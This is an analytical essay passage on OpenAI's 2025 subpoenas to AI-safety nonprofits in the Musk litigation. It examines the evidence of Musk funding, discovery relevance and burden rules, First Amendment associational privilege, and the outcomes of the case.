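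It is also hard to blame outside lawyers alone. OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI's GC Chang Shares Insights from 'Extremely Stressful' Job* (2025) that his own team is responsible for strategic choices in its lawsuits and that "we have to hold the reins". He was speaking generally, and he also said that he does not read every email about a case, so he may never have seen these requests. According to Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026), O'Leary became OpenAI's vice president of global policy in January 2026. She was the lawyer who had defended the subpoenas to the press the previous September, and OpenAI evidently did not hold that against her.

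The main problem with Lee's theory, according to thezvi, was that Kwon could have apologised for overzealous lawyers but instead called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation". OpenAI was still pointing reporters to Kwon's thread in 2026. This shows that the company stands by the subpoenas, but it is weaker evidence of what anyone wanted in August 2025, because a company in a lawsuit has good reason not to admit that its lawyers went too far.

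Many critics suspected that Lehane, who had a reputation as a political fighter long before he joined OpenAI, had a role in the subpoenas. In a talk at Amherst College that Lapowsky quotes, he said that people who attack you should "pay some type of price", at least by having their backers and motives exposed. O'Leary gave a similar reason for the subpoenas. But Lapowsky found nothing that ties Lehane to the subpoenas, and OpenAI told her that its legal team runs discovery without him. Lapowsky's publisher has received money from FLI, one of the subpoenaed groups.

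If the subpoenas were meant to intimidate the nonprofits, the reason was more likely OpenAI's restructuring than SB 53, because the restructuring was the issue the known recipients had in common. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve the restructuring. The timing is consistent with his suspicion, but also with an ordinary discovery schedule.

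OpenAI let Encode's refusal stand, which does not settle the question either. If OpenAI had badly needed the documents, it would probably have asked a judge to order Encode to produce them. Not doing so is consistent with intimidation, because the subpoena itself caused most of the stress and expense. It is also consistent with OpenAI's lawyers having asked for too much and then deciding that the answers were not worth a court fight.

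## Was OpenAI entitled to ask, and did it have grounds to suspect Musk?

OpenAI had a better legal basis for asking about Musk than many of its critics acknowledged. In its counterclaims of 9 April 2025, OpenAI accused Musk of a "relentless" campaign to damage it through press attacks, posts to his more than 200 million followers on X, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets. It asked the court to order him to stop and to hold him responsible for the harm. If Musk had also secretly paid nonprofits to attack the restructuring, OpenAI could have presented the payments as part of the same campaign, and the nonprofits would have had some of the evidence.

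On 12 August 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to dismiss the counterclaims, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* (2025). Musk had invoked the litigation privilege, which shields statements connected to a lawsuit. Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025) reported that the judge found his publicity about the bid for OpenAI too far removed from courtroom advocacy for the privilege to apply.

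OpenAI was also right that Musk had looked for allies. In a text exchange that began on 3 February 2025, he asked Zuckerberg whether he was "open to the idea of bidding on the OpenAI IP" with him and others (Fortune, 2026, reporting on messages the court had unsealed). OpenAI knew about the approach by August 2025 because Musk had disclosed it under oath, according to CTV News. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent for the bid (Rogelberg, 2025). But since Musk had been willing to ask even Zuckerberg, whom he had once challenged to a cage match, a lawyer could reasonably wonder whom else he had asked for help against OpenAI.

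Kwon applied this suspicion to the nonprofits. He wrote that Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, that it had not fully disclosed its funding, and that a safety organisation siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He made the same argument about groups that had filed nothing in the case, some of which he described as "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", because they had campaigned for the same outcome as Musk.

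O'Leary put more weight on the groups' secrecy. The Decoder quotes her as saying that they "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". She had a point that a competitor who wanted to hurt OpenAI secretly would find a small nonprofit useful, and that a denial from the nonprofit would not rule this out.

### The evidence on each group

FLI was the group with the clearest connection to Musk. He gave it $10 million in January 2015 for research on AI safety, about eleven months before he helped launch OpenAI. A gift that old is poor evidence that he was paying for a campaign in 2025, but it was a reasonable basis for asking about later gifts. The connection may also explain why OpenAI's lawyers named FLI in their requests to Calvin, since money or instructions from Musk could in theory have reached Encode through FLI.

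OpenAI had a different reason to suspect CANI, which had not publicly identified its funders. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI called CANI's chair, Jeffrey Gardner, a "prop" who was there to "hide the true identity" of an opponent. One of its clues was that Gardner lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The company's owners were an elderly couple who had named it after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street. The mistake shows that OpenAI was prepared to treat a coincidence as evidence, but it doesn't show who funded CANI.

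The case against Encode rested mostly on its amicus brief, which was less surprising than Kwon thought. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher at MIT, replied that most people who work on AI safety were sceptical of OpenAI's conversion. If most AI safety groups opposed the conversion anyway, Encode's opposition is little evidence of a link to Musk. Page joked that he expected OpenAI to subpoena Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, next, since she had also filed an amicus brief in the case.

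OpenAI had somewhat more reason to wonder about Musk's interest in California's AI bills, because he had publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024, when most large AI companies opposed it or were lukewarm. His support made it fair to ask whether he was involved in SB 53, but it was not evidence that he was.

OpenAI has pointed to little beyond the remaining groups' opinions as grounds for suspecting a link to Musk. The Midas Project may have been new, but it had very little money. Johnston told Field that if Musk was the funder, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. Bell said the foundation told them this at a meeting where it asked about the restructuring and got no answers.

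Page added that Encode, LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had all publicly criticised Musk. This makes it less likely that he was secretly funding them, though it isn't conclusive, because a secret funder might tolerate some criticism as cover. Encode and The Midas Project also denied receiving any funding from him, and Encode said it had never spoken to him.

By the end of the trial in May 2026, no evidence had become public that Musk had funded or directed any of the seven groups' campaigns. On a web page called "The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI", which was online in November 2026, OpenAI accuses Musk of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and of coordinating with Zuckerberg, but names none of the subpoenaed nonprofits. That page would have been an obvious place to mention a payment from Musk to one of them, if OpenAI had found one. The groups refused to hand over documents,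 which limits how much the omission proves, but OpenAI could also question Musk, who would have known about any payments.

### Relevance and burden

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets two main conditions for discovery. The information must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the request must be proportional to the needs of the case. A suspicion can therefore justify a question even if it is improbable or turns out to be wrong. To judge proportionality, a court considers how much is at stake, how much the information would help to resolve the dispute, which side has better access to it, what resources the parties have, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The court must also limit discovery if the same information is available from a more convenient source.

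Rule 45 requires courts to quash or modify a subpoena that imposes an undue burden. Judges tend to be more protective of non-parties because non-parties did not choose to be in the lawsuit.

In another case against Musk, for example, former Twitter employees subpoenaed six people who had advised him on his takeover of the company, including Jared Birchall, the money manager whom OpenAI named in its requests. Hughes (2026), in *Memorandum Opinion*, quashed the subpoenas because the employees had not first tried to get the material from Twitter. The employees argued that the advisers might hold private messages that Twitter lacked, but the judge considered this too speculative to justify subpoenaing outsiders first.

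That decision came from a federal court in Delaware and does not bind courts in California. OpenAI was also in a stronger position than the Twitter employees, because it had already questioned Musk under oath and, according to his lawyers, received documents about the bid from him and xAI. Reuters reported that his side had explained the lack of further documents by saying he mostly discussed the bid aloud. This is a good reason to question other people, but the obvious people to ask were the other bidders, and nobody has suggested that Encode or The Midas Project was one of them.

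Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, doubted that the requests met even the first condition. He told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, especially when the supposed links were so speculative. He thought OpenAI's approach might suit litigation between giants like X and OpenAI, but called using it on nonprofits "really oppressive". He also compared the subpoenas to Musk's own ruinous lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X.

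Grimmelmann is persuasive about Musk's claims against OpenAI. Who funded Encode had no bearing on whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust or whether Musk had sued in time. OpenAI's counterclaims are harder to dismiss as grounds for the subpoenas. Page, a strong critic of the subpoenas, accepted that the counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were well-founded and narrowly tailored, but he thought they were neither.

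Even the counterclaims had only a weak connection to any funding of nonprofits by Musk. OpenAI did not include paying nonprofits in its opening summary of his methods, and the part of the counterclaims that Mealey's describes concerned his publicity about the bid. OpenAI would have had to show both that he funded a group and that the funding was part of the unlawful conduct it alleged. Paying someone to criticise a company is not normally unlawful in itself.

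Kwon argued separately that a group like Encode, which had filed an amicus brief, becomes subject to standard legal processes when it "inserts" itself into a lawsuit. Page, who had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups, disagreed. He said that an amicus does not become a party, that nonprofits often file such briefs on questions of public policy, and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. He added that Encode had disclosed in the brief who paid for it. The timing supports him. Encode's brief was about a preliminary injunction that the judge refused in March 2025, five months before OpenAI served the subpoena, so learning who was behind the brief could no longer have affected that ruling.

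Filing a brief does not make an organisation immune from subpoena either. If Encode had held documents important to the counterclaims, OpenAI could have asked for them.

### Associational privilege

The First Amendment gives advocacy groups a further defence. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to reveal its members, because exposure could lead to reprisals and drive people away. Courts have since applied the same reasoning to donors and internal communications. The protection also applies when a private company seeks the information, because a court would order the disclosure.

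The leading case in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Two same-sex couples were challenging Proposition 8, the state's ban on same-sex marriage, and demanded internal messages from the campaign that had supported it. The appeals court protected the messages and applied a test with two steps:

1. The group must show that disclosure would probably lead to harassment, loss of members or some other chilling effect on its members' freedom to associate. It needs some evidence for this, such as sworn statements from members, but does not have to prove it conclusively.
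2. The side that wants the information must then show that its need outweighs that harm. The information must be "highly relevant", which is a stricter standard than ordinary relevance under Rule 26. The request must also be carefully tailored, and the information must not be available by less intrusive means.

An advocacy group cannot use the privilege to withhold every document. In *Perry* it covered the campaign's private internal discussions of strategy and messages, but not what the campaign had sent to the public. Later in the same case, the trial court ordered several non-party groups that had campaigned against Proposition 8 to produce some of their documents. *Perry* also would not necessarily have governed every dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas, since a dispute over Johnston's could have started in a federal court in Oklahoma, which is in a different circuit.

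No judge is known to have applied the test to these subpoenas, but the result would have depended heavily on how the requests were worded, as three of the nine show.

Request 4, about donations from Musk, would have had the best chance in court. It concerned only one donor, who was both the opposing party and the person OpenAI accused of running the campaign. If there were no donations, answering would have taken Encode almost no effort and exposed nobody. The main objection is that OpenAI could ask Musk instead, but OpenAI did not trust him, and the request also covered money he had given indirectly, so checking with the supposed recipient had some value. A judge might well have allowed the request, at least once the counterclaims were ready for discovery.

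Request 5, for every funder with amounts and dates, is much harder to defend. A donor list is the classic example of what the privilege protects, and donors to a group that criticises powerful companies may have good reasons to stay anonymous. O'Leary's best answer would be that OpenAI couldn't name a hidden competitor in advance, so only a complete list would reveal one. That explains why OpenAI wanted the list, but it doesn't show that the lawsuit required it, because the counterclaims were against Musk and xAI. Learning that a donor to Encode owned shares in some other AI company would have helped OpenAI's public relations but been of little use in court. OpenAI could have asked only about money from Musk, his companies and people acting for them, which is close to what request 4 already did.

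OpenAI could have offered to let only its outside lawyers see the list. The judges in *Perry* thought such a restriction would reduce the harm but not remove it.

A judge would probably have rejected Request 7, which sought everything about SB 53, without reaching the First Amendment. Apart from any documents about Musk's involvement, the material it sought had no evident connection to a claim or defence in the case. Encode's private discussions of how to get the bill passed also closely resemble the campaign messages that the Ninth Circuit protected. It is less clear that the privilege covers Calvin's emails to legislators' offices, because the recipients were outside Encode, but OpenAI would still have had to explain why those emails were relevant.

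Calvin wrote that OpenAI "had no legal right" to the private communications it wanted. He was very likely right about most of request 7, but not about all nine requests.

### The August 2025 ruling

Timing also weakened OpenAI's reliance on the counterclaims. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let them go ahead, but in a second phase after the trial of Musk's own claims. *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* (2025) explains that she did this because the events behind the counterclaims came after those behind Musk's breach of contract claims. OpenAI served The Midas Project one week after this decision, when the counterclaims, its best justification for the subpoena, were at least seven months from trial.

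The two sides soon disagreed about how much discovery OpenAI could take on the second phase. OpenAI had subpoenaed Meta and asked the court to make Meta produce documents about any bid. According to Rogelberg, Meta objected that it had not joined Musk's bid and that OpenAI should get relevant documents from those who had. Musk's lawyers called the discovery "expansive" and irrelevant to the current phase. OpenAI replied that its requests are targeted and "span weeks, not years".

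This dispute led to the late August ruling that Koenig reported. A magistrate judge, who handles such matters for the trial judge, postponed further discovery on the bid and Meta's role. The magistrate had earlier allowed some of it, but reconsidered after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening" (quoted by Field).

The magistrate postponed discovery on two subjects. Neither Koenig nor Field reports that the ruling covered the nonprofit subpoenas or decided whether OpenAI could ask about the groups' funders or SB 53. thezvi overstated the ruling by treating it as a rebuke for the demands on Encode. Calvin more carefully wrote that the judge had chastised OpenAI "more broadly" for its conduct in discovery. The ruling does support the nonprofits indirectly. If OpenAI had to wait for Meta's documents about the bid, even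 though Musk had approached Meta's chief executive, it had a weak case for demanding such documents immediately from Encode.

OpenAI nevertheless served FLI on 2 October, more than a month later. The subpoena did not necessarily defy the ruling, since requests about FLI's funding or its views on the restructuring would have concerned a different subject. But Aguirre described the FLI subpoena as broad, like Encode's. If it repeated the requests about Meta and the bid, OpenAI was asking a non-party for material that the magistrate had told it to wait for.

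### How the recipients responded

Calvin told Goldman that Encode, in its written objection, refused to turn over any documents because Musk did not fund it. He says OpenAI never replied, and the company would have needed a judge's order to get the documents.

Neither Goldman nor Field reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had filed a motion to compel against any of the nonprofits, and Kwon did not mention one. He wrote "Discovery is now closed, and that's that", but ended his post by complaining that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. OpenAI had been willing to go to court for Meta's documents, so it seems to have thought the nonprofits' documents were less important or harder to get.

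Kwon's remark that discovery was closed makes the FLI subpoena harder to understand. He wrote it eight days after OpenAI served FLI, when FLI would ordinarily still have had time to object. He may have meant only that discovery for the first phase was over, or been thinking only of Encode. Either way, OpenAI had left itself very little time to negotiate with FLI or enforce the subpoena before the first trial.

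None of the recipients Field interviewed said they had produced documents. Johnston had not handed over everything OpenAI wanted, but Field does not say whether he handed over anything. There is no public record of how FLI, Ekō, LASST, CANI and the San Francisco Foundation eventually responded.

The first phase ended in May 2026, when jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They therefore never considered OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which concerned Musk's efforts to hire away its employees, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They also did not hear the harassment counterclaims. Swift (2026) reported on the day of the verdict that both sides were turning to a possible second phase on Musk's antitrust claims. There has been no public report since then of a trial, settlement or withdrawal of the counterclaims. On its page about Musk, OpenAI lists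 several of his legal defeats but no judgment in its favour on the harassment claims.
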